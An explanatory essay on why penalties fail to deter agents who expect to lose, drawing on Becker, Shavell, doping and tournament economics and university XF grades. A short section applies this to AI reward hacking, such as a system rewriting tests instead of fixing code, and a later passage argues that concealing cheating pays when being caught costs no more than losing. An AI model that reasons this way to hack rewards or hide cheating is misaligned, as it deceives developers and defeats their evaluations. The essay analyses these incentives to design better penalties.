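# When being caught cheating costs no more than losing: why deterrence fails and what can restore it

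## Losing, being caught, and why the difference between them deters

Deterrence means discouraging an act by attaching a penalty to it. Courts use fines and prison terms, and referees and universities impose penalties on a smaller scale. A penalty deters people only if being caught leaves them worse off than obeying the rules would have. Someone who was going to do badly anyway may be no worse off for being caught. Economists and lawyers have known versions of this problem for decades, and it has since appeared in the training of AI systems.

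### An exam with two students

In a hypothetical pass-or-fail exam, any student caught cheating gets a mark of zero. One student has studied and has a 90% chance of passing without cheating. Another has not studied and expects a zero. Either could smuggle in a crib sheet that would guarantee a pass if nobody noticed it, but the invigilators notice half of all crib sheets.

Using the crib sheet cuts a prepared student's chance of passing from 90% to 50%, but raises an unprepared student's chance from 0% to 50%. If the university hires more invigilators, who catch 99 crib sheets in every 100, a prepared student who cheats gives up a 90% chance of passing for a 1% chance. An unprepared student who cheats still has a 1% chance instead of none, and if caught gets the mark of zero they would have got anyway.

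The exam sets a win-or-lose objective, a goal with one reward for success and a lower one for failure, whatever the margin. The unprepared student is a trailing agent, meaning a person, firm or AI system with a low chance of succeeding honestly. This honest chance, q, is 0.9 for the prepared student and 0 for the unprepared one. The cheating chance, c, is the probability that cheating succeeds if nobody detects it, which is 1 here because the crib sheet is so good. The detection probability, d, is the probability that someone catches and punishes cheating if it happens. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.99. An audit is any check that can reveal cheating, and the false-positive rate, e, is the probability that an audit leads to an honest agent being punished as a cheat.

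The losing payoff is what an agent gets for failing honestly, and the caught payoff is what it gets when it is caught cheating. The penalty gap, f, is the losing payoff minus the caught payoff. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the caught payoff is −f. In this exam f = 0, so the crib sheet is a free option for the unprepared student, meaning a choice that can improve the outcome but cannot make it worse. It is not a free option for the prepared student, who would probably pass honestly and would lose that pass if caught.

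A student can be in this position without expecting a zero. If a pass-or-fail exam has a pass mark of 40, a student heading for 35 fails whether they get 35 or are caught cheating and given 0. The lost 35 marks would matter if they counted towards a degree average. Real universities usually add a further penalty to the zero, such as a disciplinary hearing, a note on the student's record or expulsion, and any of these makes f positive.

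### The economist's account of deterrence

Economists take their standard account of deterrence from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. The essay, which Becker (1974) reprinted in a volume for the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the expected utility (the average satisfaction, weighted by probability) is higher than the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders, on this view, have much the same motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. In symbols,

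expected utility of offending = d × U(Y − F) + (1 − d) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, psychic as well as monetary, F is the punishment converted into money, and U turns income into satisfaction. So long as more income is better than less, raising either d or F lowers the total, and fewer people offend. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and by Ehrlich, based on state data for seven felonies in the United States, in which offences did fall as conviction became likelier and as punishment grew. The effect of likelihood was usually the larger of the two.

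Becker writes the punishment as a lowercase f, but here it is a capital F to distinguish it from the penalty gap, f. F is measured down from the proceeds of a successful offence, while f is measured down from an honest failure. On the exam, a zero takes away the whole value of a pass, so F = 1, the heaviest punishment the exam itself can impose. But f = 0, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than an honest student who fails. A rule-maker looking only at F could reasonably believe that cheats were being punished heavily.

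A punishment deters only if it makes offending worth less than the alternative, so the offender must have an alternative worth keeping. The account, as people usually apply it, takes this for granted. Becker's framework allows for this requirement, since he notes that a rise in the income available from legal activities reduces the incentive to enter illegal ones. The unprepared student is the opposite case, with a legal income of zero. For that student, the formula puts the gain from cheating at 1 − d, which is positive unless detection is certain. More invigilators reduce the gain but never turn it into a loss, so the theory, correctly applied, predicts that the student will cheat unless conscience or the trouble of cheating outweighs the remaining gain.

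The assumption matters most for a policy that follows from Becker's algebra, which is to catch very few offenders and punish them severely. Policing is expensive, while fines cost society almost nothing because someone else receives what the offender pays. If offenders are neutral about risk, only the product of d and F matters to them, so this policy is the cheapest way to deter them. Becker suggests that these savings help explain why Anglo-Saxon countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them severely. The policy works only if F can keep rising, which is impossible when the offender has little to take.

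### People who cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when the defendant has too little money to pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the incentive to prevent accidents, when taking more care is costly but makes an accident less likely. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can collect. Once the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, any further increase in harm gives the injurer no reason to take more care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident, L the harm and y the injurer's assets. When L exceeds y, a risk-neutral injurer minimises x + p(x)y, whereas the socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)L.

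Suppose a precaution takes $1,000 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 8%. It is worth taking because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm. But an injurer with only $30,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves them only $600 in expected payments and they skip it. The incentive to take care weakens as assets fall, and Shavell proves that below some level of wealth, an injurer who is liable for every accident takes no care at all.

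Shavell also compares strict liability, under which injurers pay for any accident they cause, with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they were careless. He finds that the negligence rule keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth, because taking care removes their liability entirely instead of making it slightly less likely. In the example above, if the $1,000 precaution counts as due care in law, taking it spares the injurer an expected payment of $3,000 (10% of $30,000). With assets below $10,000, the expected payment is less than $1,000, so even the negligence rule fails. Good conduct therefore has to lead to a better outcome than bad conduct, by enough to make up for the burden of behaving well, and honesty offers no such benefit to a student who is certain to fail.

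Shavell wrote about damages for accidents, but fines have the same limit, because a court cannot collect money that the offender does not have. The exam case is similar but not identical. The judgment-proof injurer lacks assets, whereas the trailing student lacks prospects in the exam and may be rich. Both are already in, or close to, the worst position that the penalty can put them in.

Several of the policies that Shavell reviews either add a penalty that people without assets can still suffer or keep people from acting when they have too little to lose. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets before anyone takes up a dangerous activity, though this also excludes people who could have paid for the losses they were likely to cause. They can make employers or parents liable, if these have assets of their own at stake and some control over the injurer. They can also regulate safety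 directly or use criminal penalties, above all prison, which can punish people who could not pay a money judgment. Prison is costly to society, as Shavell says. Becker counts its cost to the offender as lost earnings plus the value placed on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. By that measure, even prison is the weakest penalty for those with the worst prospects, although they still have their freedom to lose.

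### The conscripts at Great Marsh

The penalty gap can also close when a ruler punishes honest failure so severely that no worse punishment remains for anything else. The best-known example comes from China in 209 BC, under the second emperor of the Qin dynasty. The historian Sima Qian told the story about a century later, and *The Empire*, a chapter of a modern history of early China, translates the passage. Officials had sent nine hundred men to garrison a distant post at Yuyang. While the men were camped at Great Marsh, a downpour made the road impassable, and they realised they would arrive late. In Sima Qian's telling, the law required that all of them be beheaded. Two of the camp chiefs, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, reasoned that they would die whether they went on or attempted something great, so they might as well die trying to found a state.

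In the exam comparison, arriving late corresponds to failing honestly, and a crushed rebellion corresponds to being caught cheating. The penalty for both was death, so f = 0, and rebellion also offered a small chance of a throne. Chen Sheng briefly became a king. Within about half a year, their own side had killed both him and Wu Guang, but other rebels had risen by then and the dynasty fell soon afterward.

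The story is not good evidence of how deterrence works. *The Book of Han*, a later dynastic history, retells it in the chapter *Chen Sheng Xiang Ji Zhuan*, but that chapter draws on Sima Qian and so is not an independent source. In it, Chen Sheng tells the men that they should by rights be executed, and that even if they were spared, six or seven in ten would die during their service. He was trying to recruit them just after helping to kill the officers in charge, and he partly conceded that the execution might never have happened.

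Excavated legal texts give more cause for doubt. Archaeologists and collectors have recovered Qin statutes written on bamboo slips, some of which *Statutes on Corvée Labor in the Yuelu Academy Qin Dynasty Bamboo Slip Manuscripts* translates and compares. The rules are bureaucratic in tone. Officials had to draw up a contract for each labourer and record the days served, and a labourer whose parent, wife or child died could go home for the funeral. Anyone who lied about their age to claim an old man's exemption was fined two suits of armour. Local chiefs who failed to report the lie owed one suit each, and the neighbouring households a shield each, in addition to banishment. For late arrival at labour service, the statute found at Shuihudi prescribes a reprimand if the delay is a few days and a fine of a shield or a suit of armour if it is longer. Garrison duty was military service and may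 have come under harsher rules, so the slips do not prove Sima Qian wrong. But they do make a blanket death sentence for a rain delay look doubtful, and Sima Qian served the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, which had no reason to make Qin law look mild. The story is best taken as an illustration. It also shows, as the exam does not, that people respond to the penalty they believe they face. If the nine hundred thought that lateness meant death, a milder penalty in the statute could not have deterred them from rebelling.

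### The same payoffs in an AI system

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended. For example, an AI system asked to make a program pass its tests is reward hacking if it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

Developers often score such tasks 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. If they catch a hack and score it 0, the system gets the same score as it would for an honest failure. On a task within its abilities, the system, like the prepared student, would probably have succeeded honestly and risks losing that success by hacking, but on a task beyond its abilities it has nothing to lose. Experiments are needed to show whether AI models behave as these payoffs suggest.

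The most direct remedy is to make the payoff for being caught cheating lower than the payoff for losing honestly. A lexicographic penalty is stricter because it ranks outcomes first by how little rule-breaking they involve and uses winning only to break ties. A third option is to keep the penalty the same but direct more of the audits at trailing agents, who have the least to lose by cheating.

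## Why an agent that is almost sure to lose gains by cheating

With winning worth 1 and losing worth 0, an honest agent's expected payoff is simply its honest chance, q. A cheat gets −f with probability d and otherwise wins with probability c, so the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − d)c − df

Cheating pays when this is more than q, which rearranges to

d < (c − q) / (c + f)

The top of the fraction is how much the agent gains by cheating if nobody notices. The bottom is how much a cheat loses by being detected, as its expected payoff drops from c to −f. Detection deters the agent only if d is above this threshold. The formula assumes that nobody punishes honest agents by mistake, which matters more as f grows.

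With no penalty gap (f = 0), the threshold becomes 1 − q/c, so cheating pays as long as the chance of escaping detection is greater than q/c. If c is 0.8, deterring an agent with an honest chance of 0.4 takes a detection probability of 50%, rising to 75% at an honest chance of 0.2 and 98.75% at 0.01. As q falls to zero, the threshold rises to 100%.

The same payoffs apply to both a race between rivals and an exam with a pass mark. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied firms that pay workers by rank, with prizes fixed in advance, so the margin of victory does not affect pay. They found that trying to beat a fixed standard gives a worker the same incentives as trying to beat a colleague. How much workers invest in their skills depends on the spread between the winning and losing prizes, which is the unit of measurement here. If the winner gets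 $10,000 and the loser $2,000, the spread is $8,000. A disqualified cheat who gets nothing ends up $2,000 below an honest loser, so f = 0.25. Workers on piece rates, who are paid for each unit they produce, have more to lose, because even a slow worker has wages that an employer could withhold for cheating.

### A leader and a trailing agent

Suppose the leader in a contest has a 0.95 chance of winning honestly, which undetected cheating would raise to 0.99. The trailing agent has a 0.05 chance, which undetected cheating would raise to 0.8. The organisers catch 30% of cheats (d = 0.3), and a caught cheat gets the same as a loser (f = 0).

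The leader would get 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 by cheating, less than the 0.95 it gets by staying honest. The trailing agent would get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, about eleven times its honest payoff of 0.05. A detection probability of just over 4% would deter the leader, but deterring the trailing agent takes 93.75%. Even if the organisers tripled their detection rate to 90%, the trailing agent would get 0.08 by cheating, still more than its honest payoff.

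They could instead leave d at 0.3 and lower the payoff for being caught. Cheating stops benefiting the trailing agent when 0.56 − 0.3f falls to 0.05, at f = 1.7. The payoff for being caught would then have to be below the payoff for losing honestly by 1.7 times the difference between winning and losing.

The threshold depends on the ratio of q to c, so an agent is not harder to deter merely because it is behind. If cheating doubled everyone's chances, agents with honest chances of 0.05 and 0.45 would both have a threshold of 50%. Trailing agents are harder to deter only if cheating multiplies their chances by more than it multiplies the leader's. This is likely when the leader has little room to improve, but it is still an assumption. *The Economics of Doping* (Berentsen, 2002) models two unequal athletes who decide whether to take drugs before they compete, and it assumes that the drugs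 help the weaker athlete more.

In O'Sullivan's *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests*, each athlete's chance of winning equals their share of the two athletes' total talent, and a drug adds the same amount of talent to either of them. If the talents are 0.8 and 0.6, the drug adds 0.5, and only one athlete dopes, doping raises the stronger athlete's chance of winning from 57.1% to 68.4%, or the weaker athlete's from 42.9% to 57.9%. With f = 0, the formula gives thresholds of about 16% for the stronger athlete and 26% for the weaker. With the same drug and talents of 1 and 0.5, the thresholds are about 11% and 33%. These athletes are much more evenly matched than the leader and the trailing agent, and moderate testing could deter all of them.

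### Caught payoffs above, at and below the losing payoff

A caught cheat can end up better off than an honest loser, equally well off or worse off, depending on the penalty. In O'Sullivan's model, the fine is a multiple of the prize the athlete won. If the multiple is below 1, a winner who fails a drug test keeps part of the prize and may do better than an honest loser. If it is 1 and losers get no prize, both end up with nothing. If it is above 1, the caught winner is worse off. O'Sullivan notes that some economists cap the fine at the prize, while others also count bans and lost earnings, which take the total penalty above it.

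The table gives the results for the leader and the trailing agent, with d still at 0.3 in the columns that show payoffs.

| Caught payoff | Trailing agent's payoff from cheating (honest: 0.05) | Detection needed to deter the trailing agent | Leader's payoff from cheating (honest: 0.95) | Detection needed to deter the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, better than losing | 0.62 | No level is enough | 0.753 | 5.1% |
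| 0, the same as losing | 0.56 | 93.75% | 0.693 | 4.0% |
| −1, worse than losing | 0.26 | 41.7% | 0.393 | 2.0% |
| −1.7, worse than losing | 0.05 | 30% | 0.183 | 1.5% |

In the top row, even certain detection would not deter the trailing agent, because it expects 0.05 from honesty and 0.2 from getting caught. This happens whenever the caught payoff is higher than q. When the caught payoff equals the losing payoff, certain detection deters any agent with some honest chance of winning, but if that chance is very small, detection must be close to certain. When the caught payoff is below the losing payoff, a detection probability below 1 can deter any agent, even one with no honest chance of winning. For an agent with no honest chance, the threshold is c/(c + f).

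If q = 0 and f = 0, as for the unprepared student in the exam, cheating raises the agent's expected payoff at every detection probability below 1. An agent that cheats may get caught, escape and still lose, or escape and win. It gets 0 in the first two cases, the same as if it had been honest, and 1 in the third. Since no outcome leaves it worse off than honesty, the agent can see that cheating is worth trying without knowing the probabilities.

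At q = 0.05, a trailing agent that cheats still risks something, because it would have won one contest in twenty honestly and can lose that win if it is caught. This risk is small compared with the gain, since cheating raises its chance of winning from 5% to 56%.

### Why the result does not depend on a taste for risk

When f = 0, an agent's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice, because there are only two outcomes, winning and losing, and anyone who would rather win chooses the larger chance of winning. A cautious agent and a reckless one would both take a 56% chance over a 5% chance. Caution starts to matter when f is positive, because getting caught is then a third outcome, worse than losing, and a cautious agent may give it extra weight. Economists can allow for this by measuring payoffs in utility, as Berentsen does, so that the payoffs already include the agent's attitude to risk.

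Shavell found a similar pattern in the demand for liability insurance. For the injurer with $30,000 in assets and a 10% chance of a $100,000 liability, a fair premium for full cover would be $10,000, and $7,000 of that would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne. Shavell proved that even people who dislike risk will refuse such insurance if their assets are low enough, because they can't lose more than they have.

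Becker inferred a taste for risk because the likelihood of conviction affected offences more than the severity of punishment did. The payoffs here suggest another possible reason. For the trailing agent with f = 1.7, raising d by a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.33, lowers the payoff from cheating by 0.075, while raising f by a tenth lowers it by only 0.051. More detection makes the agent lose its chance at the prize more often, as well as pay the penalty more often. So even a risk-neutral agent responds more to detection, provided that the measure of punishment leaves out the lost prize. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank-Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) draws a similar distinction. In its model, the probability of an audit also changes a player's chance of disqualification, while the size of the penalty does not.

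### Hiding the cheating

An agent that has cheated can also lie about it, destroy the records or make the result look like honest work. If getting caught cheating already brings the worst payoff, getting caught lying as well adds nothing to the penalty, so deception, like cheating, gives the agent a chance to gain with nothing to lose.

Suppose concealment lowers the trailing agent's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.2. Its payoff from cheating then rises from 0.56 to 0.64. If it confessed, and the organisers treated the confession like any other proof of cheating, it would get 0. The leader's payoff from cheating would also rise, from 0.693 to 0.792, but this is still less than the 0.95 it gets from honesty, so the leader stays honest and has nothing to hide.

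A harsher penalty for cheating makes concealment more valuable, because the gain from concealment is the reduction in d multiplied by c + f. At f = 1.7, which was just enough to deter the trailing agent, concealment raises its payoff from 0.05 to 0.30 and makes cheating worthwhile again. The organisers would have to raise f to 2.95 to restore deterrence. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, treats this as a general principle of law enforcement. A sanction discourages the offence, but it also encourages those who still offend to put more effort into hiding it.

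Punishing concealment separately does not stop the trailing agent from cheating if f = 0 for cheating itself. The agent will stop hiding its cheating once the payoff for getting caught in a cover-up is more than 0.4 below the losing payoff, but it will then cheat openly, which still gives it a payoff of 0.56.

Sanchirico also argues that to deter a cover-up, the law has to punish it more than the original offence. That gives offenders a reason to cover up the cover-up, which then needs a still heavier sanction, and so on without end. Investigators can rarely tell these layers apart. Some of the law's actual responses to obstruction are weaker than this reasoning requires. For example, investigators may look harder at the original offence, but this only raises the chance of a punishment the offender already faced.

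Sanchirico therefore prefers to make concealment less effective. If employees can trade secret copies of documents for leniency, they have a reason to keep them, and the firm gains less by shredding the originals. In the formula, this keeps d from falling without any change in f. It would stop concealment from raising the trailing agent's payoff from cheating, but it would not deter the agent by itself, since that payoff was already 0.56 before any concealment.

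### Costs, scruples, bans and mistaken beliefs

At d = 0.3 and f = 0, the trailing agent expects 0.51 more from cheating than from honesty. The formula so far leaves out several things that could close this gap.

Cheating may take effort or money. O'Sullivan includes a direct cost of doping, in health or money, that athletes bear whether or not anyone catches them. Such a cost, k, comes straight off the payoff from cheating:

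(1 − d)c − df − k

To deter the trailing agent, k would have to be at least 0.51, or about half the value of winning. This is much smaller than the required penalty gap of 1.7 because the agent bears k every time it cheats but is penalized only 30% of the time. O'Sullivan's athletes gain less from cheating, so smaller costs deter them. When doping raises the weaker athlete's chance of winning from 33% to 50%, a cost of 15% of the winner's prize removes almost all of the incentive to dope. Only the weaker athlete then dopes, and only when detection probabilities and penalties are both extremely low.

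A direct cost k gives an agent with q = 0 something to lose by cheating, but a small cost changes little. At k = 0.01 and c = 0.8, deterring that agent still takes 98.75% detection. Cheating can also save effort, as when a student copies answers instead of revising, so k should be the cost minus any such saving. Kräkel's *Doping in Contest-Like Situations* lists both a cost effect and the effect on the chance of winning among the influences on whether a competitor dopes.

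Scruples enter the formula in two ways. Guilt about cheating hurts whether or not anyone finds out, so it works like k and has to be worth at least 0.51. The shame of being known as a cheat is felt only when others find out. *Peer Evaluation Tournaments* (Dufwenberg, Görlitz and Gravert, 2023) uses this second motive in a theory of contests where competitors judge each other's work and weigh the desire to win against the dislike of being identified as a cheater. If people find out only when the organisers do, shame adds to f and has to be worth 1.7. Unlike guilt, shame also gives a cheat another reason to hide the evidence.

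A ban from future contests adds their value to f, so it deters the trailing agent only if those contests are worth at least 1.7 to it. If the agent would compete honestly in later contests of the same kind, each is worth 0.05 to it, and the ban would have to cover 34 of them. A ban works much better on a normally strong competitor who is behind only today than on one who is always behind. If the stronger competitor has a 0.5 chance of winning each future contest honestly, a ban from four is enough.

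The calculation changes if the trailing agent plans to cheat in the later contests, because a ban would also take away those opportunities. If it does not discount the future, seven such contests are worth about 1.71, which is just enough to deter it from cheating now. It then has a reason to wait and cheat in the last seven, when it has less to lose.

An agent acts on what it believes its chances to be, and Becker's approach does not assume that people have perfect knowledge. At d = 0.3, the trailing agent would stay honest if it believed that its honest chance was at least 0.56, when it was really 0.05. That threshold would rise to 0.7 if the agent were also overconfident about cheating and felt sure of winning whenever it escaped detection. Exaggerated fears could also keep it honest, if it thought that detection was at least 93.75% likely or that cheating hardly ever worked. A mistaken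 belief can also lead the leader to cheat, which it would do if it thought its honest chance was below 0.693. This error would need to be only about half as large as the overconfidence that would keep the trailing agent honest.

None of these influences has to close the whole gap alone. Suppose effort and guilt each lower the trailing agent's payoff from cheating by 0.1, and a ban would lower it by another 0.5. At d = 0.3, the agent still gets 0.21 by cheating, about four times its honest payoff. But the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 93.75% to about 42%, which a well-funded organiser might reach.

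### Rivals who respond to each other

So far q and c have been fixed, which is reasonable for an exam or any other task with a set standard. But in a contest, both depend on whether the rival cheats. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* finds that this can produce more than one equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone.

Suppose the leader and the trailing agent are the only competitors and decide secretly and at the same time whether to cheat. If the organisers catch one of them, the other wins. If both cheat and neither is caught, their advantages cancel and the original odds return, as in Berentsen's model. With d = 0.3 and f = 0, their payoffs are as follows.

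| | Trailing agent stays honest | Trailing agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays honest | Leader 0.95, trailing agent 0.05 | Leader 0.44, trailing agent 0.56 |
| Leader cheats | Leader 0.693, trailing agent 0.307 | Leader 0.676, trailing agent 0.235 |

If the trailing agent cheats, the leader does better by cheating too. If the leader cheats, the trailing agent does better by staying honest and hoping that the organisers catch the leader. But if the trailing agent stays honest, so does the leader, and then the trailing agent does better by cheating. No pair of definite choices is therefore stable. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent cheats with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cheating and staying honest. The leader cheats about 88% of the time and the trailing agent about 52%.

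This reverses the simple prediction that trailing agents cheat more. Berentsen found the same reversal in his model without drug tests. When the drugs are effective enough, the favourite is more likely than the underdog to take them, and for some parameter values the favourite is also less likely to win than if there were no drugs. In the example here, the leader's chance of winning falls from 95% to about 68%.

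Rivalry can also weaken the motive to cheat. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) finds that in contests between teams, the gain from cheating shrinks as the other team becomes more likely to cheat. This holds for the trailing agent, which prefers honesty once it thinks the leader is more than about 88% likely to cheat. The leader becomes more inclined to cheat as its rival becomes more likely to, because its honest lead is then much less secure.

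The simple prediction holds again when detection is likely enough. Stowe and Gilpatric found that the leading player has more incentive to cheat when audits are unlikely, and the trailing player has more when they are likely. In the example, both agents always cheat if d is below about 0.16 and sometimes cheat if it is between 0.16 and 0.44. Above 0.44, the leader stays honest whatever its rival does, but the trailing agent keeps cheating until d reaches 0.9375.

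## Making the penalty worse than losing

Organisers who cannot catch more cheats can still deter them by pushing the caught payoff below the losing payoff. Solving the basic inequality for f gives the smallest penalty gap that keeps an agent honest:

f = ((1 − d)c − q) / d

Deterring the trailing agent with q = 0.05 and c = 0.8 requires a gap of 0.7 if the organisers catch half of all cheats, 1.7 if they catch 30%, 6.7 if they catch 10%, and about 74 if they catch 1%. Becker's cheap combination of rare detection and severe punishment can therefore require a penalty many times as large as the prize.

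When detection is good, the penalty only needs to be slightly worse than losing. In the exam where invigilators notice 99 of every 100 crib sheets, a penalty on top of failing would deter the unprepared student if it outweighed slightly more than a hundredth of the value of a pass.

### Lowering one payoff or raising the other

The formula depends only on how much worse getting caught is than losing, relative to how much better winning is than losing. Organisers can therefore open the gap by taking more from cheats or by giving honest losers something that cheats forfeit. Suppose a contest between two people pays the winner $10,000 and pays nothing to the loser or a caught cheat. The table shows four ways to reach the gap of 1.7 that deters the trailing agent at d = 0.3, assuming q and c stay the same.

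| Method | Winner gets | Honest loser gets | Caught cheat gets | Total prize money | Winner's lead over loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $10,000 | $0 | −$17,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment to everyone not caught | $27,000 | $17,000 | $0 | $44,000 | $10,000 |
| Consolation prize on top of the existing prize | $10,000 | $6,296 | $0 | $16,296 | $3,704 |
| Consolation prize out of the existing prize | $6,136 | $3,864 | $0 | $10,000 | $2,272 |

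The fine and the general payment give the agent the same incentives, but the payment costs the organisers $34,000 more. A consolation prize is much cheaper than the general payment because each dollar for honest losers puts them a dollar further above a caught cheat and also a dollar closer to the winner, which leaves less to gain by cheating. At a required gap of 1.7, a dollar of consolation replaces $2.70 of fine. However, the consolation prize also leaves less to gain by trying hard.

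### A grade worse than an F

An F counts as zero in an American student's grade point average, so an F for cheating lowers the average no further than an F for not knowing the material. Some universities have added another grade, the XF, to distinguish the two. Under a rule in the Washington Administrative Code (2014), Eastern Washington University also counts an XF as 0.0, but the transcript shows that the student failed for violating academic integrity standards. Gallaudet University's *Undergraduate Academic Integrity Course Grades* has a similar rule and also bars students with an XF from university-sponsored extracurricular activities.

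An XF and an F are worth the same number of grade points, so the transcript mark has to supply most or all of the penalty gap. If invigilators notice half of all crib sheets, the gap needed to deter the unprepared student is 1, meaning an XF would have to be as much worse than an F as a pass is better. That is plausible for someone applying to graduate school, but much less so for someone who will never show the transcript to anyone.

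Some universities also let students have the X removed. At Eastern Washington, students can generally ask, only once, for the XF to become an ordinary F after a year if they have completed a seminar on academic integrity and committed no further violation. East Carolina University's *Removal of X From Transcript* also sets a wait of twelve months. A first-year student can therefore have the X removed before graduating, while a final-year student may have to look for work with it still on the transcript. The possibility of removal weakens the original threat, but it gives students who already have an XF a reason to behave, because another violation would keep the X in place. The University of Maryland's *XF Removal Petition Process* excluded students with a "Permanent XF", so they did not have this incentive.

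### Bans, fines and a fund that pays out after retirement

As retirement approaches, an athlete has more to lose under the XF but less to lose from a ban. To fix this weakness of bans, *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests* (Wu, 2019) proposes a fund into which athletes must pay part of their winnings. They can draw the money only after their careers end, and only if they have never been caught doping.

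In Wu's model, athletes compete over several seasons. An athlete's performance is effort multiplied by ability, and multiplied again if the athlete dopes. Each athlete's share of the prize money depends on how their performance compares with their rivals' average. Wu compares the fund with a fine that takes the athlete's entire prize share for the season, and with a ban that excludes the athlete from the next season but lets them keep this season's winnings. Under the fund, an athlete caught once forfeits everything they have paid in, along with the contributions still due from later seasons.

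Suppose an athlete wins 200 units in each of three seasons and pays 35% of that, 70 units, into the fund each time. Getting caught costs 210 units whether it happens in the first season or the last. A ban costs roughly a season's income in the first two seasons and nothing in the last, so the model predicts that every athlete facing a ban will dope in the final season. The fund also helps when tests can't yet detect a drug, because organisers can retest old samples before they pay out, whereas a ban no longer matters to someone who has retired.

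Wu tested the three penalties on 270 people at the University of Adelaide. Groups of three competed for shares of 600 units in each of three periods, knowing everyone's assigned ability in advance. Before each period, they chose whether to "dope", which raised their performance by 20% and, when there was a penalty, carried a 30% chance of detection. They then competed by adding up strings of numbers, and lost one unit for every second they spent on it. Wu set the fund's contributions and a small payment to banned players so that the expected loss from doping would be about the same under each penalty.

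Without a penalty, participants chose to dope 87% of the time. The rate was 30.6% with the ban, 17.5% with the fine and 10.6% with the fund. The ban did worse entirely because of the last period, when 60% of the participants facing it doped. Once Wu allowed for that period, the ban was not significantly different from the other penalties. The evidence that the fund deters doping better than the fine is weak. The difference was not significant in a comparison of groups (p = 0.16) and was marginal in regressions that controlled for individual characteristics (p = 0.07 to 0.08). The fund had a clearer advantage in effort, as its participants solved about 12% more sums than those facing the fine. Wu suggests that loss aversion may explain the fund's lower doping rate, because people are reluctant to lose money they already think of as theirs.

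The experiment is a good test of how penalties work at the end of a career, but we can learn little from it about contestants with almost no chance of winning. Everyone received a share of the prize, so even weak players had something to lose. If all three players solved nine sums, which is close to the average, the one with the lowest ability would get 119 units by staying clean and expect about 98 by doping under the fine. Wu shows in the model that the better a player's rivals perform, the smaller the share a fine can take away and the greater the incentive to dope.

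The fund has the same weakness, since it consists of past winnings. In a contest that pays only the winner, an athlete with five earlier wins would have 1.75 prizes in the fund, just enough to deter them in a last contest where they have become the trailing agent. An athlete who has never won would have nothing in it. The fund also stops working once it is forfeited, and in Wu's model, anyone caught once dopes for the rest of their career. Letting athletes start a new fund, as some universities let students remove an X, would give them something to lose again.

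### Prizes that honest losers keep

A prize for losing gives even a contestant with no past success something to forfeit. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* emphasises that the prize structure affects both the costs and the benefits of cheating, and the working-paper version recommends prizes for non-winners to reduce spending on monitoring. In the two-person contest, deterring the trailing agent requires a detection probability of 93.75% without a consolation prize, about 71% with a $2,000 prize, and about 42% with a $5,000 prize.

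Kräkel builds this into a model of doping. Losers receive a prize of their own, and disqualified athletes receive nothing, so the loser's prize acts as a base salary that dopers put at risk. Leaving aside the cost of training, an athlete whose rival is clean will also stay clean if

loser's prize / prize spread > ((1 − d)c − q) / d

The left side is the penalty gap, and the right side is the formula for the gap needed. Kräkel therefore recommends that an organiser who wants to prevent doping offer a large loser's prize and a small spread. The small spread would also discourage contestants from sabotaging each other.

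The drawback is that contestants train less. In the model, each athlete trains until the extra effort is no longer worth the increase in the expected prize, which is proportional to the spread. An organiser who pays for the consolation prize out of the original $10,000 cuts the spread by 77%. Less training might be acceptable for a qualifying exam, where the purpose is to find out who is competent, but it could defeat the purpose of a sales contest.

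The consolation could be a second chance instead of money. A university could let students who fail honestly retake the exam and refuse this to students it catches cheating. If invigilators notice half of all crib sheets, an unprepared student has a 50% chance of passing by cheating now. If the student has at least a 50% chance of passing the resit honestly, offering it removes the incentive to cheat, assuming that passing later is worth as much as passing now. It may also weaken the incentive to study for the first exam.

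A consolation prize that depends on losing badly can encourage people to lose on purpose. In another of Wu's experiments, pairs of people competed at addition for 15 Australian dollars, and the loser received 5 dollars only with a final score of 1 or less. Weaker players lost deliberately, and most of those who did skipped questions from the start, although they would have done better to try to win first. Paying every honest loser the same amount avoids rewarding an especially bad performance, but it does not restore the effort lost by narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes.

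### Limits on what a penalty can take

A fine of $17,000 deters someone who has only $2,000 no more than a fine of $2,000 would. Shavell made the same point about accidents. With a spread of $10,000, the largest gap a fine can create for that person is 0.2. Kräkel raises the same objection to proposals for heavy fines in sport. Organisers could collect a deposit before the contest and return it to everyone they don't catch cheating, but this would shut out honest people who can't afford it.

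Organisers could also extend the penalty to someone with more to lose. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* considers a manager, such as a coach, who benefits from the contestant's cheating and can influence the decision to cheat. When the two share a fixed fine, the manager has a reason to oppose cheating, but the contestant has less to fear. The theory predicts that sharing a high fine will reduce cheating and that sharing a low one can increase it. In the experiment, sharing reduced cheating when fines were high and did not increase it when they were low. On this evidence, sharing a low fine is less risky than the theory suggests, but organisers still need a high fine for sharing to help.

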